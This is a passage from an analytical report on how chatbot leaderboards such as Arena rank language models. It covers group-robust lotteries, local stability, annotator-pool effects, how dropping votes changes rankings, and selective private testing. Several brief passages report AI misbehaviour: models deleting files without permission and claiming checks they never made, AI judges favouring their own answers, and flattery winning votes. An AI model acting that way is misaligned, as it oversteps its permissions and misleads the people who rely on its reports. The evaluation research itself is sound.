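On Arena, the maximal lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to fit it, while the robust lottery's was about 2 points lower. The maximal lottery wins at least 50% on the fitted votes, so a 6-point gap means that it won about 44% of held-out votes against its toughest opponent. The robust lottery's smaller gap shows that it fits less to chance, but not that it does better on new votes from the whole population, because its win rate on the fitted votes is lower.

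The measurements for individual groups are very noisy. The held-out fifth of the 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts is 513 votes, or about two for each of the 253 pairs of models. In HUMAINE's smallest ethnic group, the held-out fifth contains fewer than three votes per pair. Averaging over 200 resampled data sets smooths the curves but doesn't add votes.

Chance also affects which models are in the set. In the resampled Arena votes, o3 gained weight as the radius grew, but it is not in the robust lottery fitted to all the votes. The table is therefore better evidence that several models suit different groups than that these four are the right ones.

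### Agreement and the absence of a cycle

Robust lotteries require group labels. Two electorates from Haghtalab and colleagues, each voting on six models, show what can go wrong without them. In both, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise vote 60–40. Neither has a cycle, and *a* is the Condorcet winner in both, so the maximal lottery and every Condorcet method put *a* first.

Yet 40% of the first electorate prefer *f* to all of the top three models, and nobody in the second does. People can therefore disagree even when there is no cycle, because a firm 60% majority produces a consistent ranking however strongly the other 40% object.

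Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to detect this kind of exclusion. A set of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside the set,

$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in the set}) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

If $k$ places are shared equally among the users, any group making up $1/k$ of the users has a claim to one place. A larger group has been left out if all its members would rather have the same omitted model. A ranking is locally stable if, for every $k$, its top $k$ models leave out no such group.

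For the first electorate, the ranking from *a* to *f* passes at the top and fails further down:

| Models included | Largest share preferring one omitted model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 40% | 100% |
| *a*, *b* | 40% | 50% |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 40% | 33% |
| *a* to *d* | 40% | 25% |
| *a* to *e* | 40% | 20% |

Moving *f* up to third place fixes all the failures, because the top three then include each voter's favourite. The same change would not help in the second electorate, where *f* is everyone's fourth choice.

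An analyst who knew each user's faction in the first electorate could reach a similar answer with a robust lottery, which would give *a* and *f* 50% each. Local stability doesn't require knowing the factions, because it counts any sufficiently large set of users who want the same omitted model, even if they share no recorded trait such as age or language.

In the two-group example, about 43 of the 100 people with fixed rankings put A first, 42 put C first and 16 put B first. Any two models form a locally stable set, because no model is the first choice of more than 50% of people. But choosing A and C leaves only 16 people without their first choice, compared with 42 for A and B, and 43 for B and C. A and C are also the two models in the robust lottery. Local stability is a minimum standard, and an organisation can still look for the set that leaves the fewest people without their first choice.

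### Finding a locally stable set

Checking local stability directly requires each person's full ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues instead build the set in rounds, by asking each user for a limited number of comparisons:

1. Choose about $k/2$ models. The algorithm first calculates a lottery over possible sets of that size, under which few users are likely to prefer any one omitted model to the whole set drawn. It then picks one set from that lottery.
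2. Compare the chosen set with other sets drawn from the same lottery. A user counts as satisfied if his or her favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as the favourite in about a quarter of the other sets.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the rest, with about half as many models as before.
4. Combine the models from all the rounds.

After each round, at most about a quarter of the remaining users are still unsatisfied. The number of models chosen only halves from one round to the next, so each round chooses more models per remaining user than the one before.

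The $16/k$ guarantee is the sum of the bounds from each round. In the first round, the lottery ensures that the probability of a user preferring a given omitted model to a randomly drawn set, averaged over users, is at most $2/k$. A satisfied user who prefers that model to the chosen set must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the sets in the lottery, so at most $4 \times 2/k = 8/k$ of users can be satisfied and still prefer the omitted model. The second round has half as many models but a quarter as many users, so it adds at most $4/k$. Later rounds add at most $2/k$, $1/k$ and so on.

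The algorithm therefore guarantees local stability only up to a factor of 16, plus an allowance for sampling error. For ten models, $16/k$ is 160%, which no share of users can exceed, so the guarantee rules anything out only when the set has more than 16 models. The factor rises to about 19 when the error allowance $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and to about 39 when it is 0.05.

To produce a full ranking, the algorithm finds sets of doubling size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and lists their models one set after another, leaving out repeats. This multiplies the factor by another four. The models added from each set are in arbitrary order, so a model's place doesn't mean that people prefer it to the next one. If *f* came third in the first electorate's ranking, a reader might wrongly conclude that most people prefer it to *d*.

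### How many votes each person must cast

The method needs several votes from each user. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows roughly in proportion to $k$, and it also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 400 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. With only 20 models, a perfectly consistent person could give a complete ranking in fewer than 70 comparisons, which might be easier. The method saves effort mainly when the leaderboard has many models and the chosen set is small.

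Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user on average, which Aiyer and Shao (2026) cite in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* as evidence that repeated votes from one person are scarce. They aim to rank models by average usefulness, which depends on both which model people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. One comparison from each user can't reveal the strength of a preference, even with an unlimited number of users, because a vote for A looks the same whether that person would choose A 55% or 95% of the time.

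Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed from one user on one task grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average usefulness between any two models. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of comparisons. One of their methods randomly varies how many comparisons each user makes, so that most users make only a few and the average per user stays constant however small the gap is.

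Both papers need several votes from each person, but for different reasons. Aiyer and Shao ask the same person to compare the same two models several times and assume that the answers vary independently. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that a person's answer about the same pair would never change, so they ask each person about different pairs. Real annotators probably fall somewhere in between, and a study could repeat some pairs to measure how often people change their minds.

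Haghtalab and colleagues' method also has to choose each new pair based on the user's earlier answers, so it can't run on votes that a site has already collected. This is why they tested it on simulated users.

### Results on data derived from Arena

For the simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in 2025 Arena votes and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They treated each category as a cluster of users, sized in proportion to its votes. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on their cluster's ranking. A parameter $\phi$ controlled the amount of variation, from 0.1, where most users nearly match their cluster, to 0.9, where they differ widely.

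The overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models when $\phi$ was 0.1, and for the top five when $\phi$ was 0.5. Failing at five models means that more than 20% of the simulated users preferred the same omitted model to all five. Both of Haghtalab and colleagues' methods for producing a ranking passed at every length and every value of $\phi$. The method that adds one model at a time did slightly better than the other, although it has no strong theoretical guarantee.

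The Bradley-Terry ranking passed the test in every case when $\phi$ was 0.9. Very diverse users rarely agree on which omitted model they would prefer, so no group is large enough to claim a place for one. A ranking can therefore pass either because it serves users well or because they are too divided to form a large enough group.

The results show that a real leaderboard could exclude a large group, which the proven factor of 16 is too weak to rule out. They don't establish that Arena's leaderboard did exclude one. The simulation assumes that people divide into groups by prompt category and that each person's preferences stay the same across tasks.

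### A portfolio of rankings

Moondra and colleagues suggest publishing several rankings instead of one. They started with their rankings for 388 language and task groups, plus one fitted to all the votes. They then searched for the smallest set of rankings that covers most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the model that won at least a chosen probability of winning.

Moondra and colleagues tested this on 89,193 decisive Arena votes. With a required probability of 65%, five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters of preferences.

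The coverage figure doesn't support that conclusion, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicted its winner. Suppose a set contains one ranking and its exact reverse, both with large gaps between the models. One of the two would predict the winner of any vote, so the set would cover every vote even if the annotators chose at random.

The five chosen rankings suggest that this is a serious problem. They came from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian prompts requiring specialist knowledge. A few dozen votes spread over 52 models produce extreme scores that can strongly contradict one another. When the required probability was 95%, seven rankings were enough to cover 95% of votes, although nobody could predict Arena votes that accurately in advance.

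A fairer test would choose a ranking for each held-out vote from the language and task of its prompt, without looking at the winner, and then measure how well that ranking predicts the vote. Someone choosing a model would use a portfolio of rankings the same way, since they don't know in advance which ranking will turn out to be right.

Moondra and colleagues also used the rankings to choose sets of models. Here a model covers a vote if they estimate at least an 80% chance that the voter would like it as much as the actual winner. They compared two search methods, one that adds the most useful ranking at each step and one based on integer programming, with simply taking the models at the top of the overall ranking:

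| Number of models | Step-by-step search | Integer programming | Top of the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 16.2% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| 6 | 61.1% | 39.3% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 51.9% | 34.5% |

The overall ranking does poorly partly because three of its first five models are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably appeal to the same people. This overlap is a good reason to look for models that complement one another. But the percentages are hard to compare because the second and third columns must be based on different measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the first model in both, yet it covers 16.2% of votes in one and 10.6% in the other.

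Each estimate also starts from a single vote between two models. Moondra and colleagues use the rankings that predicted the vote, including those fitted to very small groups, to infer what that voter would think of the other 50 models. The sets could be useful as candidates for a new study in which the same people try every model in a set.

### Small, noisy and arbitrary groups

A rule that protects the worst-off group can give that group too much influence. When a robust lottery allows any weights, group size has no effect. If group 1 made up only 1% of annotators in the two-group example, the lottery would still be 55% A and 45% C. It would guarantee the whole pool a win rate of 28%, while C alone would guarantee 50%.

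A smaller radius prevents this. With $\rho = 0.1$, a group with 1% of the votes could count for at most 11%, and the robust lottery would choose C alone. Khalaf and colleagues provide a formula for a radius that allows for sampling error in the group weights. For their Arena votes, it gives about 0.024 at 95% confidence. An analyst who uses a radius of 1 therefore either is guarding against something much larger than sampling error, such as a future change in the user base, or has decided that each group deserves protection regardless of its size.

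That formula treats each group's margins as exact, but small groups have the least precise margins. Suppose all 23 models in the Arena analysis were equally popular in every language. With about 10 votes per pair, as on Chinese prompts, a typical model would appear to win only about 26% of votes against its toughest opponent, even after smoothing. With 103 votes per pair, as on English prompts, the figure would be about 41%. A worst-case rule would treat Chinese-speaking users as poorly served because they cast fewer votes.

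Some of the most extreme reversals between languages that Khalaf and colleagues found involve only five votes from one language, which shows how easily this could happen. Partially pooling the groups' margins before calculating the lottery would help, as would requiring a minimum number of votes per pair. The analyst could also repeat the calculation with margins drawn from their plausible ranges and publish only the models that usually remain.

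The result also depends on how the analyst divides annotators into groups. Suppose everyone in one half of group 2 prefers C to A, 80% of the other half do, and the halves agree about the other pairs. Treating the halves as separate groups changes the robust lottery from 55% A and 45% C to about 50% each, even though the votes are the same. A finer division can lower the guarantee but never raise it, because it adds new worst cases. This is another reason to fix the groups before looking at the votes.

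Local stability is less vulnerable to these problems, because a group needs more than $1/k$ of all users to claim a place in the set and the analyst doesn't choose the groups. But it guarantees nothing to smaller groups. If speakers of a language make up 5% of users, a set of ten models can serve none of them well and still be locally stable.

### When someone needs a single model

Many readers of a leaderboard want to know which model to use, and a list of probabilities doesn't tell them directly. But many companies now run several AI systems for different purposes, as Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*. They judge a set of models by its best member on each task. In their small experiments, sets of models with complementary strengths could significantly outperform equally large sets of the individually strongest models.

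That measure assumes someone can identify the best answer each time. A company that offers several models has to pay for them and either let users choose or build software that sends each request to a suitable model.

The benefit can be large when users choose for themselves. If group 1 uses A and group 2 uses C, each group gets its favourite model. The robust lottery guarantees only 28% with the same two models because it assigns them at random, so many people get the one they dislike. An organisation that can offer a choice should therefore treat the models in the lottery as a shortlist and ignore their exact probabilities.

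The probabilities matter when users can't choose a model themselves. A company could send 55% of requests to A and 45% to C, and the guarantee would hold on average over many requests. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes using maximal lotteries in training. A language model already produces different answers with different probabilities, and developers could train it so that those probabilities match a maximal lottery over the possible answers.

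A single random draw that commits everyone to one model is harder to defend. The expected win rate is the same, but if the draw picks C, group 1 has to keep a model that it almost never prefers to A. Choosing the model with the highest probability in the maximal lottery doesn't solve this either, because that model is B, which wins only 5% of group 1's votes against A.

If the organisation must pick one model, it can apply the same worst-case test to single models instead of lotteries. In the two-group example, A has the best result, with at least 10% of votes in each group, compared with 5% for B and 0.3% for C. But A comes last by average win rate in the pooled votes. The organisation would have to decide whether protecting the worse-off group matters more than following the pooled result. A guarantee of only 10% is also a sign that no single model serves both groups well.

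## Checking how stable the ranking is

A confidence interval estimates how much a model's score might change if similar people cast the same number of new votes. It assumes that the group weights, the pool of annotators and the list of models stay the same. An analyst can test how much the ranking depends on each of these by changing it and refitting the scores.

### Resampling votes and annotators

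The analyst resamples the votes by drawing a data set of the same size from the real votes, allowing repeats, and then fits the ranking again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the scores vary by chance. Arena calculated its intervals this way until July 2025, when it switched to a direct formula.

Resampling also shows how often the order changes, which can't be read from separate intervals for each model. Arena gave the leader 1,550 ± 13 points from 3,309 votes and the runner-up 1,547 ± 7 points from 15,792 votes on a version of its leaderboard that leaves out ties. If the two errors are independent, the runner-up would score higher than the leader in about 35% of resamples.

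When people vote more than once, the analyst should resample annotators, keeping each person's votes together. This can widen the intervals noticeably. If the variance were inflated by a factor of 1.71, as Bakshi and colleagues found on Arena, the leader's interval would grow from ±13 to about ±17.

The analyst should also resample within each group to keep the mix of groups fixed. In the two-group example, with 1,000 votes on each pair, the majority cycle appears in about 99% of resamples drawn this way. If the analyst ignores the groups when resampling, each group's share of the votes varies between resamples, and the cycle appears in only about 93%.

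### Varying the group weights

More votes make an interval narrower, but the interval applies only to the mix of groups that cast those votes. In the two-group example, raising group 1's weight from 35% to 45% reverses the ranking, no matter how many votes each group has cast.

With two groups, the share of the total weight that must move to change which of two models wins is the winner's lead above 50% divided by the difference between its win rates in the two groups. If A gets 56% of the votes against B in one group and 46% in the other, and the groups have equal weight, A wins with 51% overall. The lead is 1 point and the groups differ by 10, so B draws level once a tenth of the total weight moves to the second group. If A had won 53% in one group and 51% in the other, no change in the weights could put B ahead.

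The mix can also change when a site changes how it collects votes. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats. These votes come disproportionately from longer queries, harder prompts and coding, so they give those tasks more weight as well as narrowing the confidence intervals.

### Replacing one annotator pool with another

Reweighting can only use the groups that voted. To find out whether other annotators would have produced a different ranking, a study needs two pools of people to judge the same answers.

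*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared annotator pools in two existing data sets, each covering six models. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts both judged 292 items.

The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of items, so there was often no majority. Jha therefore focused on items where each pool was unanimous.

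| Data set | Items with both pools unanimous | Different verdicts, including ties | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0 of 6 |

Many reversals on individual items therefore cancelled out in the rankings. Reversals also occurred between models that weren't closely matched. Jha divided all the MultiPref items into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models, and the pools' verdicts differed on 48% to 51% of items in each third.

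The reversal rate depends on how the analyst treats split pools. Counting every split as a tie gives 2.5%, because the same roughly 265 reversals are then divided by all 10,461 items. Breaking splits in favour of the first answer gives 29.8%. The ranking stayed the same under four of the five rules Jha tried. The fifth changed the positions of four models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first.

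The 9.2% figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from expertise, because two pools of similar people would also sometimes reach opposite verdicts. Suppose an item's four annotators split two to two. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs, and only one puts the people who agree together. So if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences, the two experts would choose one answer and the two crowdworkers the other on about a third of these items. A share well above a third would be evidence that the pools differ, but Jha doesn't report this comparison.

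### The chance that two models swap places

A ranking may stay the same only because the models were far apart, so Jha measured how much each model's average win rate changed between the expert and crowd labels. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Two models swap places if the lower one gains more on the higher one than the gap between them. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two of them is larger than that of one by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and Jha puts it at 2.6 points. For a gap of $g$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the chance of a swap is

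$$\Pr(\text{swap}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. One pair of neighbours in MultiPref was only 0.8 points apart. Dividing 0.8 by 2.6 gives 0.31, and $\Phi(0.31)$ is 0.62, so the pair had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance falls to 5% at a gap of about 4.3 points.

A longer leaderboard has more neighbouring pairs and usually smaller gaps. If $K$ models are evenly spaced and the pairs are treated as independent, the chance that at least one pair swaps is

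$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^{K-1}.$$

This formula reproduces Jha's estimates, which spread different numbers of models over the same range of win rates:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The estimates assume that changes in win rate are normally distributed, independent between models and equally large on any leaderboard. Jha had only six models from which to estimate their size. By a rough calculation, chance alone would also produce changes of about 1 point with this many items, so the true effect of changing pools is probably somewhat smaller than the measured change.

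To support the 28% estimate, Jha resampled the items and ranked the models again for both pools. At least one model changed rank in 28.2% of resamples. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula assumed equal gaps between models. With the real gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, the same formula gives a chance of just over 60%. The two calculations also measure different things. Resampling items keeps the same two pools, whose rankings happened to match, while the formula estimates the effect of a new change of pool. The general conclusion still holds, since models on real leaderboards are often closer together than the formula assumes.

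### AI judges and the choice of pool

An organisation might replace its annotators with an AI judge to save money. Jha tested three such judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref items, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The agreement rates below cover only items where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreement with crowdworkers | Agreement with experts | Winner reversed when the order changed |
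|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers. The differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when all items are included, and the confidence intervals for two judges then touch zero. Jha suggests that the judges' training data may have come mostly from crowdworkers, but couldn't check this.

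The answer format mattered more than the pool. When Jha asked one judge for a single digit instead of a structured answer, it gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of items. A ranking from an AI judge therefore needs its own stability checks, with different answer orders and output formats.

### How close the leading models on Arena are

In September 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard were within about 15 points of each other. By 22 November the range had grown to 26 points, according to Arena, mostly because Google's new models had moved ahead. The fifth- to tenth-place models were still only 6 points apart, from 1,507 to 1,501. In Arena's category for software and IT prompts, the leader was just 1 point ahead, at 1,549 to 1,548.

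Jha's formula uses the gap between two models' average win rates against the same opponents, so we first have to convert these scores into win rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of 51.0%. The gap between their average win rates is about 1.0 percentage point if the opponents are as strong as the two models, and about 0.8 percentage points if the two models beat them around 75% of the time.

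The table assumes equally strong opponents. It shows the chance of a swap both if Jha's standard deviation of 2.6 points applies to Arena and if the true figure is half that.

| Models compared | Difference in score | Gap in average win rate | Chance of a swap, $s$ = 2.6 | Chance of a swap, $s$ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 7 | 1.0 points | 35% | 22% |
| 5th and 10th | 6 | 0.9 points | 37% | 25% |
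| 1st and 10th | 26 | 3.7 points | 8% | 0.2% |

With the larger standard deviation, at least one pair of neighbours in the top ten would swap with over 99% probability. These estimates are rough, because Jha's models were older and the switch was between experts and crowdworkers, not between two sets of Arena users. Still, a different pool would probably change the exact order of the top ten, though the first-placed model would probably stay ahead of the tenth.

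### Removing a few votes

An analyst can also ask how few votes would have to disappear for the leader to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a quick way to find them:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores and pick two closely ranked models.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
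3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms that any change is real, but the search can miss small sets of votes that would also change the order.

The most influential votes are often surprising ones. If the scores predict that a model will beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss to that opponent pulls the model's score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equally rated one.

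In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version rose from second place to first.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals, which let several models share first place. In the last column below, a change means that a model joined or left the set of models in first place.

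| Votes from people | Total votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the set in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Losing votes at random does much less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top-ranked model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The top-ranked model never changed in the other data sets.

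The test picks votes that all shift the ranking in the same direction, so it will always find a few whose removal can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. The Chatbot Arena result therefore shows mainly that two models were almost level, not that the removed votes were mistaken. Sports rankings have the same weakness. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But its ranking was also fairly stable when an AI judge replaced the experts, with 40 of 2,400 votes needed to change the leader. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench covers only six models, with larger gaps between them.

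The test is most useful for finding votes to inspect. If first place depends on a few votes, an analyst can read the conversations behind them and look for spam or mistakes, as long as the same rules apply to votes for either model. Where people vote repeatedly, it would also make sense to remove one annotator's votes at a time to see whether one person's votes determine which model comes first.

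The same calculation works for current scores. On the Arena leaderboard without ties, the top model had 3,309 votes and led by 3 points. By a rough calculation, removing about 30 of its wins over models of similar strength would erase that lead.

### Adding or removing a model

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, removing one AI model from the data should change the gap between two others only by chance. If it isn't, the gap can change systematically, as in the two-group example, where adding a near-copy of B moved A from last place to first. The confidence intervals don't measure this effect because they are computed for a fixed list of AI models. An analyst can test for it by leaving out each AI model in turn, then each company's models together, and recording the largest change near the top of the ranking.

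A model's rank can also change when its score hardly does. According to 凤凰网, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 24th place to 29th on Arena between the weekly summaries of 16 and 23 November 2026, although its score dropped by only 3 points. Three new models had entered above it, accounting for three of the five places it lost.

Removing models from new battles makes comparisons between retired and newer models less reliable, because different people judged them on different prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

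### Selective testing on Arena

Companies can influence which models appear on the leaderboard by testing several versions privately and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

This is another form of the "lottery ticket" effect that Hays and colleagues describe. To demonstrate it, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals this wide, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, but a company that can publish only the higher score still benefits from such gaps.

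The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of roughly 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's side, objects that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated versions were assumed to differ. It also argues that finding a better version is part of a benchmark's job and only the gain from luck is a bias.

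Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points to the best score from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, because the best of 50 equally good versions is expected to score about 2.25 standard errors above its true level. An 11-point gain is far less than 100 points, but it still matters on a close leaderboard. On 22 November, it would have lifted the tenth-placed model from 1,501 to 1,512, level with the models in third and fourth.

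Arena says that this bias disappears as new votes arrive, but the speed depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, a model that enters with an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes will still have a bias of about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes, and 1 point after 30,000 new votes in total. Dropping the pre-release votes would remove the bias immediately, but the score would be less precise at first.

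Singh and colleagues also argued that Arena gave some companies an unfair advantage in collecting data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. It also said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

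Arena has since adopted some changes its critics wanted. It has listed retired models publicly since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In September 2025, Arena began marking scores as "preliminary" for models tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires companies to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical when a model joins the leaderboard before its general release.

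Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private versions, for example three per company at a time, and for every score to be published. Arena's current policy includes neither measure. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model.

Scores on Arena have recently tended to fall a little after a model's debut. The Chinese news report *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives the opening scores of four leading models. By 22 November, Argon had lost 5 points, Claude Opus 5.5 had lost 2, and Carbon and Meta's Muse Wonder had lost 1 each. The opening scores may have been high by chance, or the models may since have faced stronger opponents or different voters. Arena could help to separate these explanations by also publishing scores based only on votes cast after release. It has restricted votes by date before, when it recalculated Claude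 Fable 5's scores on four of its other leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards.

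## What the results can and cannot be used for

A ranking can be stable and still be the wrong evidence for a decision. Different decisions need different parts of the results:

| Decision | Result to use |
|---|---|
| Choosing one model for known users | Group results, reweighted to match those users |
| Running a service with several models | A set of models that suit different users |
| Claiming publicly that a model is best | A tier for a named population, with the group results |
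| Training or checking an AI judge | Individual votes, with the annotator pool named |

### Choosing one model for known users

An organisation that knows what share of its users belongs to each group should weight the group results by those shares, as in post-stratification. In the two-group example, a company with 30% of its users in group 1 should choose C, and one with 60% should choose A. The published pool, with 40% of its votes from group 1, produces a cycle, so neither company can use it to choose a model.

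The choice of model also depends on its intended use. In HUMAINE, Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style, so it may be better suited to writing reports than to being a pleasant chat assistant. Small differences between these rankings deserve little weight, though, because participants seem to have mostly recorded one general impression. Prolific found that a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in their answers to the five questions.

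### Offering several models

A service that can run several models should start with a set of models, such as A and C in the two-group example, and then match users to them. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router, built from more than 5 million votes, that sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best. One version came first on Arena's overall leaderboard with 1,500 points, and a faster version scored 1,495.

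Choosing a model by prompt works when models are good at different tasks. It doesn't help when two people send the same prompt and want different answers, as groups 1 and 2 might. The service would then have to let people choose the model themselves or use their earlier votes to choose it for them.

### Claiming that a model is best

Arena's announcement ranks Max first overall and in every major category but doesn't describe the voters. A claim is more useful if it specifies the population and any groups that disagree. For example, HUMAINE's results support the claim that American and British adults preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to the 27 other models tested, although Americans aged 18 to 34 put Magistral Medium first.

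The claim should also say "preferred" instead of "best". Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks. If the votes can't separate the leading models, the claim should name the whole tier.

### Training or checking an AI judge

Developers train and test AI judges on individual votes, so disagreements that cancel out in a ranking still matter. On the MultiPref items where the experts all agreed with one another and so did the crowdworkers, a developer who tested an AI judge only against the crowdworkers would mark it wrong 23.6% of the time, even if it matched the experts perfectly.

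On items where most crowdworkers disagreed with most experts, one of the judges Jha tested sided with the crowdworkers 46.3% of the time and with the experts 34.0%. Jha therefore recommends naming the annotator pool when reporting how often a judge agrees with people. Jha expects the choice of pool to affect models trained on individual votes as well, but didn't test this.

Developers should also check whether an AI judge favors its own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those same answers.

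### Votes as evidence of safety

HUMAINE participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that safety is hard to judge in this kind of conversation. They favor the second explanation, because participants chose their own topics and most conversations gave them little to compare. Someone who asks about football or a recipe won't learn whether a model would help with something dangerous, so a tie is not evidence that two models are equally safe.

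Ordinary conversations also rarely reveal uncommon failures. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, there would be an 82% chance that 2,000 comparisons contained no example of it.

Safety tests deliberately put models in situations where they might fail. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes 904 scenarios that test honesty, safety and other behaviour by giving models conflicting instructions, simulated tools and increasing pressure over several turns. Arena itself now publishes a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions of models carrying out real tasks. In some sessions, models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they never made, which a person who saw only the final answer could easily miss.

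### Helpfulness and flattery

A low rank doesn't show that a model's answers are worse in every respect. Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. People found them careful but clinical. That may be a sensible reason to prefer another model for conversation, but it is weak evidence of which model gives correct answers.

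Voters also slightly favor flattering answers. Prolific used an AI judge to score how flattering each answer was, and compared the scores with 49,383 votes. Each standard deviation of flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33 in the pooled votes, and by 1.12 after accounting for the general strength of the two models. In an otherwise even match, that means winning 57% and 53% of votes, respectively. Achieving the user's goal mattered more, with an odds ratio of 1.28 after the same adjustment.

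The gap between 1.33 and 1.12 suggests that the more popular models in these votes also flattered more. Prolific attributes the gap to weak models that happen to be flattering, but those would lower the pooled figure, because their flattering answers would tend to lose. Either way, a developer who trained a model on the pooled votes would overestimate how much people value flattery. The leaderboard might not reveal the added flattery, because the models' relative scores could stay the same if they all became equally more flattering.

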